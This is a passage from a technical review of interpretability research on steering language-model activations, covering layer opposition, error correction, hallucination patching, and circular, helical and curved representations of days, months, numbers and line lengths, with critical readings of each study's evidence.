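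Two layers could write in opposite directions because both respond to the same text. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more, and the relationship was close to linear. When they removed it completely, the next layer sometimes added content in the missing direction. Rushing and Nanda found a similar effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. When they deleted single attention heads, later components made up for part of the loss, by amounts that varied widely from case to case.

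Patrawala and colleagues then asked which directions the next layer opposes. For a small push along a direction $v$, the layer's own response has a component $\lambda$ times the push along $v$, so the residual stream afterwards contains

$$(1+\lambda)\,\delta$$

along that direction. If $\lambda$ is −1, nothing remains, and if it is 0.5, the push grows by half. They calculated $\lambda$ for the fifty directions that mattered most in the previous layer's contribution. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the values clustered near −1 and near 0.5. Where they did not, the values clustered at zero. So a layer can erase a push along one direction and amplify a push along another. The calculation covers only what happens along $v$, and a layer that cancels a push there may still write its effects elsewhere.

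Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer deletes those that don't fit the context. In the number 1,808,202, for example, one layer might mark the final "202" as belonging to hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the millions. They have not tested this idea. If it is right, the opposition is part of normal processing, and a steering vector is opposed only when it happens to point along a feature the next layer would delete anyway.

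Opposition between neighbouring layers is also unlikely to be the general cause of plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions* reports plateaus in GPT-2 and Phi, where neighbouring layers did not oppose each other, and an exception in Gemma, where they did.

### Testing for feature-specific error correction

A theoretical reason to expect some correction is that a network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between their overlapping directions but keep the real signals. Such a network should therefore be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of features.

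Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they found the angle at which the change crossed a threshold, first for each direction alone ($\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$) and then for mixtures. They fitted

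$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $\varphi$ sets the mixture and $\alpha$ is the angle at which that mixture crosses the threshold. If $p = 2$, mixtures cross as easily as pure directions. If $p$ is larger, they need a bigger push.

These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
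|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised to have a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

For matched prompts, $p$ was also above 2 in five other models, and it fell steadily towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions towards random ones.

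The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions mixed in equal parts, the formula gives

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1} = 2^{\frac12-\frac1p}$$

With $p = 2.42$, the mixture needs a push only 6% larger than either direction alone. If each direction had a fully independent threshold, the mixture would need a push 41% larger. The true effect may be bigger, because the tested directions probably match the model's features only roughly. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3–2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity with them was about 0.8.

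Dilution can't produce this result, because it affects all directions equally and the rotation held the activation's length fixed. Saturation could produce it if later layers apply a separate threshold to each feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two other possible explanations, learned robustness and a mechanism that returns off-manifold activations to a curved manifold without recognising individual features. They also report that, in preliminary searches, some directions with a high $p$ did not otherwise behave like features.

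### Wrong answers as basins of attraction

The boldest claim about attractors in the generation loop concerns hallucination, where a model states something false. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran Qwen2.5-1.5B twenty times on each of 61 prompts, choosing tokens with some randomness. According to the paper, 27 prompts produced both correct and hallucinated answers. For example, the model sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes named Yangon. Akarlar then patched activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt, one layer at a time, just after the first token.

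Patching an activation from a hallucinated run into a correct run caused a hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials. The reverse patch produced a correct answer in at most 33.3%. Averaged over the layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The asymmetry has a simpler explanation. When Akarlar reran the patched prompts without intervention, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. If a patch merely disrupted a run and made the model answer afresh, about 90% of correct runs would stop being correct. Some of those would count as neither correct nor hallucinated, but Akarlar reports no baseline for how often an irrelevant patch turns a correct run into a hallucination. Without that baseline, the 87.5% figure can't show that hallucinated states are attractors.

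The evidence that correction takes sustained effort is weak too. At layer 20, the success rate rose from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four. But the paper's figures for a single patch at that layer and step range from 12.5% to 33.3%, which is unsurprising with 24 trials per condition.

The text already written may also keep the model on the wrong answer. By the time of the patch, the model has written the start of that answer, and patching an activation doesn't change those words. This could explain why deleting a direction that predicted hallucination did not prevent hallucination in Akarlar's experiments, and why the signal came back within two or three tokens. The answer does persist as the model generates, but perhaps only because its beginning is in the text. One could test this by changing the written token and the activation separately.

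Models can also recover from steering while they write. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steers models with sparse autoencoder directions and reports consistency checks that operate during generation in at least one large model. It also reports that researchers can deliberately strengthen these checks. A model could recover this way by reading its own steered text, even if the pushed activation never moves back toward its original value.

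### Small differences that change the whole text

Jaca and colleagues studied the same loop without randomness, so that identical inputs always gave identical text. They changed the prompt's embeddings by a tiny amount, about the size of the rounding error in the model's 16-bit arithmetic, and compared the resulting texts. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced the same tokens at first, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly.

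Both phases result from the model choosing a token at each step. As long as both runs choose the same token, the next step begins from the same embedding, and the small difference remains only in the stored results for the prompt. Once the difference changes the choice between two nearly tied tokens, the texts differ, and every later step takes different text as input.

To check that attention carries the disturbance forward, Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens the model could read. The runs never separated with a window of one token, but separated almost at once with very small windows. They also never separated with medium windows, because the altered prompt left the window before any token changed. With large windows, they separated after a delay.

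This shows that the generated text is very sensitive to its starting point. It is less clear whether this is chaos in the strict sense, in which small differences grow exponentially. Exponential curves generally fitted these distances poorly because the growth came in jumps. The experiments on generated text also used only one small model.

### Which attractor tests language models have passed

Varying the size of a push reveals thresholds beyond which the output changes. There is also fair evidence that later layers remove some pushes along the direction of the push. But none of these experiments pushed activations along the set, as researchers did in flies and mice, so they don't show whether an activation stays at a new value. They also didn't cut off attention to earlier tokens after a push across layers, so the context may be restoring the activations.

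"Partial correction in some directions" therefore describes the results between layers so far better than "attractor", which is too strong. For generated text, the experiments show that an early token can commit a model to an answer, but they don't show that the answer's activations attract nearby activations.

### Choosing the strength and layer of a steering vector

The plateaus affect steering whichever explanation of them is right. Because the answer can change suddenly as the push grows, testing two or three strengths can miss the useful range. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work that had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest observed value. They suspect that the push had to overwhelm the next layer's opposition, which began to weaken once they more than doubled the previous layer's contribution. They propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't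 oppose, but they have not tried this.

The strength of a push is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made Gemma write about poverty by rotating an activation 30 degrees, which amounts to a push about half as long as the activation. Hahami and colleagues used the same absolute strengths at every layer. At layer 0, their strongest vectors moved the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by 3.2 logits (the raw scores for each token), while vectors at layer 20 and beyond moved it by about 0.4 on average in the opposite direction. Activations in Llama grow with depth, so the later pushes were smaller relative to the activations, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer.

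The layer itself still matters because an early push gives the model more layers in which to use the new information or cancel it. In the Othello network, later layers cancelled the edits to the discs.

A push may also take effect late. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that disrupting the high-variance directions closest to the predicted token changed language models' text immediately, while disrupting the next group of directions changed it only several tokens later. Measuring only the next token would miss such an effect. But over a longer text, even a push the size of a rounding error can eventually change the output, so a steering experiment on long texts needs a comparison with random pushes of the same size.

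## Overwriting a position on a circle, helix or counting curve

When researchers know the shape on which a model stores a variable, they can overwrite its position with that of another value and check whether the answer changes to match. This gives the edit an exact target, which most of the pushes described so far lacked. Researchers have made such edits to weekdays and months on circles, numbers on a helix, and the length of a line of text on a curve. A successful edit shows that later layers read the variable from the place that was edited, but not that the model calculates with the shape, for example by moving six steps around the circle of months to add six months. Whether it does varies from shape to shape.

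### Writing a new day onto the circle

Engels and colleagues combined each of the seven days with offsets from one to seven to make 49 prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is". The same scheme with twelve months gave 144 prompts. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month prompts correctly but only 29 of the weekday ones, while Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 has both circles, but it answered only 10 month prompts and 8 weekday prompts correctly, which is close to guessing. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) used nearly the same 49 weekday prompts and reports accuracies of 86% for a Llama model, 59% for Mistral and 77% for Qwen.

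To write in a new day, Engels and colleagues collected the activations at the day's token and kept their five leading principal components. A regression then found the linear readout that came closest to placing the days at evenly spaced points on a circle. They call this readout a circular probe. If $W$ projects an activation onto the five components, $P$ is the probe and $c(\alpha')$ is the point on the unit circle for the new day, the edited activation is

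$$h^* = \bar h + W^\top P^{+}\big(c(\alpha') - P\,W\,\bar h\big)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over all the prompts. The pseudo-inverse $P^{+}$ gives the smallest change in the five components that the probe maps to the desired change on the circle. (The paper prints the last term as $\bar h$ alone, but a 4,096-dimensional vector can't be subtracted from a two-dimensional one, so the probe has to be applied to the average first.) The new position comes from the day's label, not from a run on another prompt, so the edit doesn't bring in other information from such a run.

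This gave 294 edits per layer for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, changing the angle had almost the same effect as patching in the whole activation from a run about the new day or month. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month to the last token of the prompt.

Engels and colleagues then overwrote activations in layer 5 of Mistral with points that don't correspond to any day. They tried 100 angles and, at each angle, 21 radii from zero to twice the circle's radius. The model's preferred answer followed the angle. An edit with the right angle but the wrong radius may therefore still work, provided nothing else in the activation encodes a different day.

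A probe fitted in the plane that a sparse autoencoder had found without labels worked nearly as well as the ordinary circular probe. At layer 8, it left the logit of the original answer 2.01 below that of the new one, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. When applied at layer 6, the same ordinary probe failed, leaving the original answer 0.03 ahead, but the same autoencoder-based probe still put the new answer 2.32 ahead. The ordinary probe had perhaps fitted details of these prompts at layer 8, whereas the autoencoder learned its directions from a much larger body of text.

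### What averaging out the rest assumes

The edit replaces everything outside the circle with its average over prompts. Engels and colleagues did this because the model may keep other copies of the day, and copies that still encoded the original day could counteract the edit. The result shows that the circle is enough to produce the new answer when no other copy conflicts with it, but not that the model normally relies on the circle more than on the other copies.

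Averaging also complicates one of their comparisons. The circular edit usually did better than patching all five components from another run, which is surprising because the five components contain the circle. But the five-component patch left the remaining dimensions unchanged, including anything they encoded about the old day, so the circular edit may have done better because it erased more of that information.

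Another assumption is that the model uses nothing else from that token, or that whatever else it uses is the same in every prompt. This is reasonable for 49 prompts built from one template, where the offset is still available at its own token. In ordinary text, the activation at "Monday" may also encode what happened on that Monday, and averaging would delete that information.

Even a perfect edit would not show how the model does the arithmetic. Later layers might use the angle only to look up which of the seven days it is, which would fit the interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekdays are separate directions. Llama 3 8B's errors are also hard to explain with a simple rotation, which should work equally well from every day. The model answered "Tuesday" to six of the seven questions that started from Thursday, and was right only for offsets of five and seven.

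### Adding numbers on a helix

For ordinary addition there is better evidence about the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98%. In all three, the activation at the token for a number $a$ is roughly

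$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^\top$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ gives each of the nine terms a direction in activation space. A line and one circle make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. The periods suit decimal numbers: position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and position on the one of period 2 tells odd from even.

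Adding the angles of two numbers on a circle gives the angle of their sum, as on a clock face. In 42 + 35, the last digits are at 72 and 180 degrees on the circle of period 10, and their sum, 252 degrees, is the position of 7. On the circle of period 100, 151.2 and 126 degrees add up to 277.2, the position of 77. The numbers 25 and 125 share a position on each of the circles, because a difference of 100 is a whole number of turns, so only the straight line distinguishes them.

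Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. In their account, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

To test the first step, they ran a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. They then measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from patching in the true activation. It compares the helix with the true activation's nine leading principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial curve with nine terms:

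| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the true activation and the polynomial only 37%, so the effect depends on the circles, not just on having a smooth curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, while one fitted to 80% of the numbers worked on the rest. Deleting the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. This is evidence that the helix is necessary, whereas the weekday experiment showed only that the circle was sufficient. However, the helix did worse than the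 principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so these tasks seem to use something that the helix leaves out. For the task "a modulo 2", the figures above 100% mean little because even the true activation raised the logit by only 0.98.

There are reasons for a model to use circles rather than a straight line for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and tried adding numbers along that line. For answers up to 100, fewer than 20% of the sums landed nearest to the right answer, whereas GPT-J itself got over 80% right. GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with its using circles. When it gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly ten 74% of the time, and an error of ten doesn't change the position on the circles of period 2, 5 or 10.

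The addition step itself is less certain. Adding angles requires products, since

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate where the MLPs compute them. The helix for the sum also fitted the last token less well in Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that this model adds somewhat differently because its MLPs are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two values.

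### Comparing lengths on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces a different calculation almost from start to finish in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict where lines break in text wrapped to a fixed width, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the usual line width, and the length of the next word, none of which appears explicitly in the tokens.

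The 150 centroids, one for each number of characters so far, follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional probes and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They identified those quantities from the directions of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Ten of these directions tile the curve, with two or three active at a time.

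The curvature lets the model compare two counts. An attention head scores an earlier token by taking a dot product between a vector from the current token and one from the earlier token. If the current count $i$ and the line width $k$ both lay on straight lines through zero, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. That product only grows, so it cannot single out the moment when the two are close. On a circle, the head can rotate one count before taking the product. With $u(x) = (\cos\omega x, \sin\omega x)$ and a rotation $R$ by $\omega\varepsilon$,

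$$R\,u(i)\cdot u(k) = \cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

which is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters are left, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights do the equivalent on the real curve. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar for both, but several heads with different offsets can do so together.

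The model rotates a curve for the previous comparison, but the last step hardly uses curvature, and a linear readout is enough. The number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, on curves that bend only moderately. Whether the word fits depends on the difference between the two, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages scored 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

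To test the role of the count, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and whose next word was "aluminum". They changed the count to $c$ by swapping one centroid for another:

$$h^* = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made this edit in three neighbouring early layers at the last two tokens, keeping the counts at those tokens six characters apart. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. In a broader test, deleting those dimensions strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break.

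Unlike the circular edit for weekdays, this one leaves the rest of the activation in place. But it is ordinary vector addition from one known centroid to another. It confirms that the count controls the decision, while the evidence for the rotation comes from the heads' weights. The targeted edit was tested on a single prompt, in a model whose weights are not public.

Changing the text instead of the activations gives some further support. The characters "@@" mark positions in records of code changes, and some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had been 79% likely. Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that were as disruptive as "@@" mostly came from code too, and the pairs that lowered the probability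 of a break more also tended to draw more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break. Unnatural activations caused by editing cannot explain the effect, because only the text was changed.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the counting curve in open models, using lines of 150 characters. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B have smooth curves that fit almost entirely into three dimensions, and the count was easiest to read at layers 5 to 11, later than in Claude. GPT-2-family models predicted only 12–20% of the line breaks, and the one whose activations T-Tech examined had a much less orderly curve. T-Tech did not intervene on any of the models, so it is unclear whether they compare lengths by rotation.

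### Adding months in base 10

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six to August's number to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though the twelve months form a ring and so seem ideal for rotation. Their main evidence is a set of patches between different tasks.

They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, they could separately swap the starting month with 93% accuracy and the offset with 98% accuracy. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but they could swap the answer instead. They found the same change at the same place for weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums.

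They then copied the answer subspace from a month question into an unrelated addition prompt. After a patch from "six months after August", the model output 14, whereas it might have output "February" or 2 if layer 18 had already produced February. Across the month questions, the model output the expected total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the patch never made it output a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March and would be the same point on a circle of months, but they led to different numbers. Even for questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct total in 63% of cases.

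The stray hundreds suggest that the model represents numbers on circles like those of Kantamneni and Tegmark, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. This is compatible with Feucht and colleagues' explanation that the model never needs the hundreds for such small totals.

Patching in the opposite direction also worked. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into any month question should make the model answer February. At layer 18, such patches succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without a patch.

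Feucht and colleagues also used the circular probes of Engels and colleagues to look for the circle directly. They found it consistently across layers at the token of the starting month or day. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum in layer 18.

### The 28 neurons that add

The sum depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their outputs lie largely within the answer subspace for plain addition. They then silenced either these neurons or all the others in that MLP:

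| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 active | The 28 silenced | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Silencing the 28 neurons left accuracy well above guessing, so the model must have other ways to reach some of the answers. Still, neurons chosen for plain addition had a surprisingly large effect on problems about months.

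The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. Two neurons of period 2 distinguish odd totals from even ones. Silencing just those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one of the two values the neuron multiplies depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour, and the other depends mainly on the offset. Adding angles requires products of this kind, which Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for in GPT-J but didn't find. The outputs of each group of neurons add up to a vector that points roughly to the right total on that group's circle, though Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons follow the cosine formula exactly.

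### Steering the sum by its angles

Feucht and colleagues also tried to write in a new total. They trained probes on plain addition to read the sine and cosine of the total for each period $T$, then used them on months, weekdays and hours. To change the total to $n'$, they computed for each period

$$\tilde h = h + (\kappa\, r_T\sin\theta_T - \hat s_T)\,\hat w_{\sin} + (\kappa\, r_T\cos\theta_T - \hat c_T)\,\hat w_{\cos}, \qquad \theta_T = \frac{2\pi n'}{T}$$

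where $\hat s_T$ and $\hat c_T$ are the probes' original readings, $r_T$ is the original distance from the centre, and the $\hat w$ are the probes' directions. With $\kappa = 1$, the edit would aim for a new angle at the same radius. Feucht and colleagues used $\kappa = 10$.

Averaged over prompts, steering moved the probability to the intended answers, but it was less reliable on individual prompts. It mostly worked on "Seven months after January" and largely failed on "Three months after January".

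A tenfold radius is far outside the normal range. Feucht and colleagues take it as a sign that these features alone may not override what later layers compute. However, the patches between tasks worked with activations of ordinary size, so the sum can't be that hard to change. The probes' directions may instead capture only part of its representation. Plain regressions can find directions that read a variable accurately but steer it poorly, as happened with birth years in Llama-2-7B. The weekday edits in Mistral needed no such amplification, but they also erased everything that could have conflicted with the new day.

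The weekday results are the weakest evidence for base-10 addition. Monday has no obvious number, and the patches between tasks were consistent only if Monday counted as 5. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

### What the month circle does

The results on circles and on base-10 addition are compatible because they concern different steps. Engels and colleagues changed the starting month at its own token in early layers. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token at layer 18, after the model had copied the month there. If the model uses the circle to identify August and then converts the month to the number 8, replacing August's angle with October's would make it add six to 10 and answer April. Rotating six months around the circle from October would also give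 April, so the edit's success doesn't show whether the model adds numbers or rotates.

Engels and colleagues suggested that late MLPs in Mistral might answer the weekday questions by rotation, adding angles. They based this on a clear circle for the answer in layer 25, which they found after subtracting everything that the starting day and the offset could explain separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circle for the answer also appears late, but only after the model has finished the sum, so such a circle may just be how the model stores the result. Mistral could still work differently, since Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama.

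The models' mistakes are mixed evidence for base-10 addition over rotation. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the total was at most 12, but only 68% of those with totals from 13 to 24. Feucht and colleagues argue that a model using rotation would find four months after November no harder than four months after January. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model tested with differently worded questions, answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, although 78 of the 144 run past December. So these models don't all have trouble with the turn of the year, and the patches between tasks are much better evidence for base-10 addition.

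The model may still use the month circle in the arithmetic after layer 18. To get from 14 to February, it has to discard a full year, and 14 and 2 are the same point on a circle of twelve months. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February, or how it handles questions that count backwards, such as four months before July.

In such a model, the right target for an edit depends on the step. An early edit can change the starting month on the month circle. At the last token in layer 18, the edit has to change a decimal total. Rotating by one twelfth of a turn would not work there, because there is no month circle at that point.

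## Steering along a fitted curve instead of a straight line

When researchers replace a model's representation of Monday with that of Thursday, only the endpoint matters. For a partial change, such as slightly raising the model's estimate of a quantity, the path between the two values matters too. Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of a ring or other curve, with manifold steering, which follows a curve fitted to ordinary activations.

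### Fitting the curve and moving along it

They gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of question:

| Task | Example | Possible answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Which day is four days after Monday? | 7 | 49 |
| Months | Which month is four months after January? | 12 | 84 |
| Letters | Which letter is two after M? | 24 | 48 |
| Ages | Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob? | 91 | 909 |

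To repeat the experiment for one task, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Run every prompt and save the activation at the last token in layer 28, close to the end of the model's 32 layers.
2. Use PCA to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions.
3. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. Two days after Monday and three days after Sunday both count towards Wednesday, so the centroids represent answers and not the days named in the questions.
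4. Give each centroid an intrinsic coordinate $u$. For letters and ages, this is the position in the sequence. For weekdays and months, it is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two principal components.
5. Fit a cubic spline $s(u)$ through the centroids, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly, and this one passes exactly through every centroid.

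The two routes from a start centroid $h_0$ to an end centroid $h_1$ are then

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the centroids' coordinates and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Linear steering interpolates between the activations, and manifold steering interpolates between the coordinates. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, manifold steering is therefore still on the weekday ring, while linear steering is near its centre.

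Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along each route. At each point they overwrote the activation in 16 prompts, let the remaining layers run, and averaged the output probabilities. Ordinary steering adds a vector to the activation the prompt produces, but here both routes start from a centroid, regardless of the prompt's own answer.

### A second curve through the outputs

To judge the results, they needed a description of the model's natural outputs. They recorded the probability of each answer on unmodified runs, merged different spellings of the same word, and put all other tokens into a single "other" entry. They averaged these distributions for each correct answer and took the square root of every probability. The squares of the new numbers add up to 1, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere. In this space, the straight-line distance divided by $\sqrt2$ is the Hellinger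 distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q \rVert$$

An ordinary spline would leave the sphere between the points, so Wurgaft and colleagues flattened the sphere onto a plane that touches it near the middle of the data, fitted the spline there and mapped the curve back onto the sphere. For weekdays, this output curve is also a loop, because the model gives most of the leftover probability to the days next to its answer.

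They scored a route by how far its outputs strayed from this curve. At each of the 50 points, they computed

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

where $p$ is the steered output and $q$ is the closest distribution on the output curve, and then added up the results. Suppose a natural "Monday" output gives Monday 80% and its two neighbours 10% each. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday would be at a distance of 0.46 from it, while an identical output would be at zero.

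### Distances, steering and the reverse test

The table gives the results of three comparisons. The distance correlations compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The reverse test, explained below, has a maximum score of 1.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
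| Distance correlation, in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Total distance from natural outputs, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total distance from natural outputs, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, optimised path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test, straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The distance correlations are the least convincing of the three. If both curves passed through the letters in the same arbitrary order, distances along each would still grow with the number of steps between two letters, and the correlation would still be high. The comparison also puts straight-line distance at a disadvantage. The outputs for ages 20 and 50 hardly overlap, and neither do those for 20 and 80, so the direct Hellinger distance is close to its maximum of 1 for both pairs, while distance along the output curve keeps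 growing. It would be fairer to compare straight-line distances between activations with direct distances between outputs.

The steering results are stronger evidence because they come from interventions. On average, manifold steering stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than linear steering did. It moved probability steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, whereas linear steering made it jump between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any valid answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, has an interactive version in which the straight line between two weekdays leads to predictions that aren't days at all.

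The size of the gain differs more between weekdays and ages than the ratio suggests. Dividing the weekday totals by the 50 points gives 0.019 for linear steering and 0.007 for manifold steering. These values correspond to overlaps of 98% and 99% with the closest natural output, so the average weekday output was nearly natural with either method. For ages, the overlaps were 76% for linear steering and 90% for manifold steering.

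The score also doesn't measure whether the output passes through the days in order. If an output switched instantly from a natural "Monday" to a natural "Thursday", every point would lie on the output curve and the score would be zero. The evidence that manifold steering follows the order of the days therefore comes from the plotted probabilities.

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 evenly spaced distributions on the output curve between two values, then searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line between the centroids and could change only the first 32 principal components. It did not use the activation curve, yet the path it found was closer to that curve than the straight line was. They measured closeness as the share of a path's variation still explained after replacing each of its points with the closest point on the manifold-steering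 path.

Even a perfect match to the outputs would not determine the activations. The weekday outputs have eight entries that add up to 1, so at most seven are independent, while the search could vary 32 numbers. Near any solution, there are therefore at least 25 directions in which moving the activations barely changes the outputs, and the path's position along them depends on the starting point and the search method. With this much freedom, the search would not be expected to reproduce the curve exactly, so its movement towards the curve is notable. The result also depends on restricting the search to the dimensions in which natural activations vary most.

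### Steering as a choice of geometry

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as shortest routes under different definitions of length. In a Riemannian geometry, a matrix $G(h)$ sets the cost of a small step $\Delta h$ from the point $h$. The step has the length

$$\sqrt{\Delta h^\top G(h)\,\Delta h}$$

and the length of a path is the sum over all its steps, when the steps are very small. The paper defines three versions of $G$:

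$$G_I = I, \qquad G_E(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta}\,I, \qquad G_F(h) = J(h)^\top g\,J(h) + \epsilon I$$

**Flat geometry** ($G_I$) charges the same for a step anywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line.

**Density geometry** ($G_E$) counts a step as longer where natural activations are rare. The term $e^{-E(h)}$ is large where they are common, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the range of the weighting. On a weekday ring of radius 1, the distance from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 along the ring and 1.95 straight across. The ring is the shorter route under $G_E$ if each unit through empty space counts as more than 1.4 times as long as a unit along the ring.

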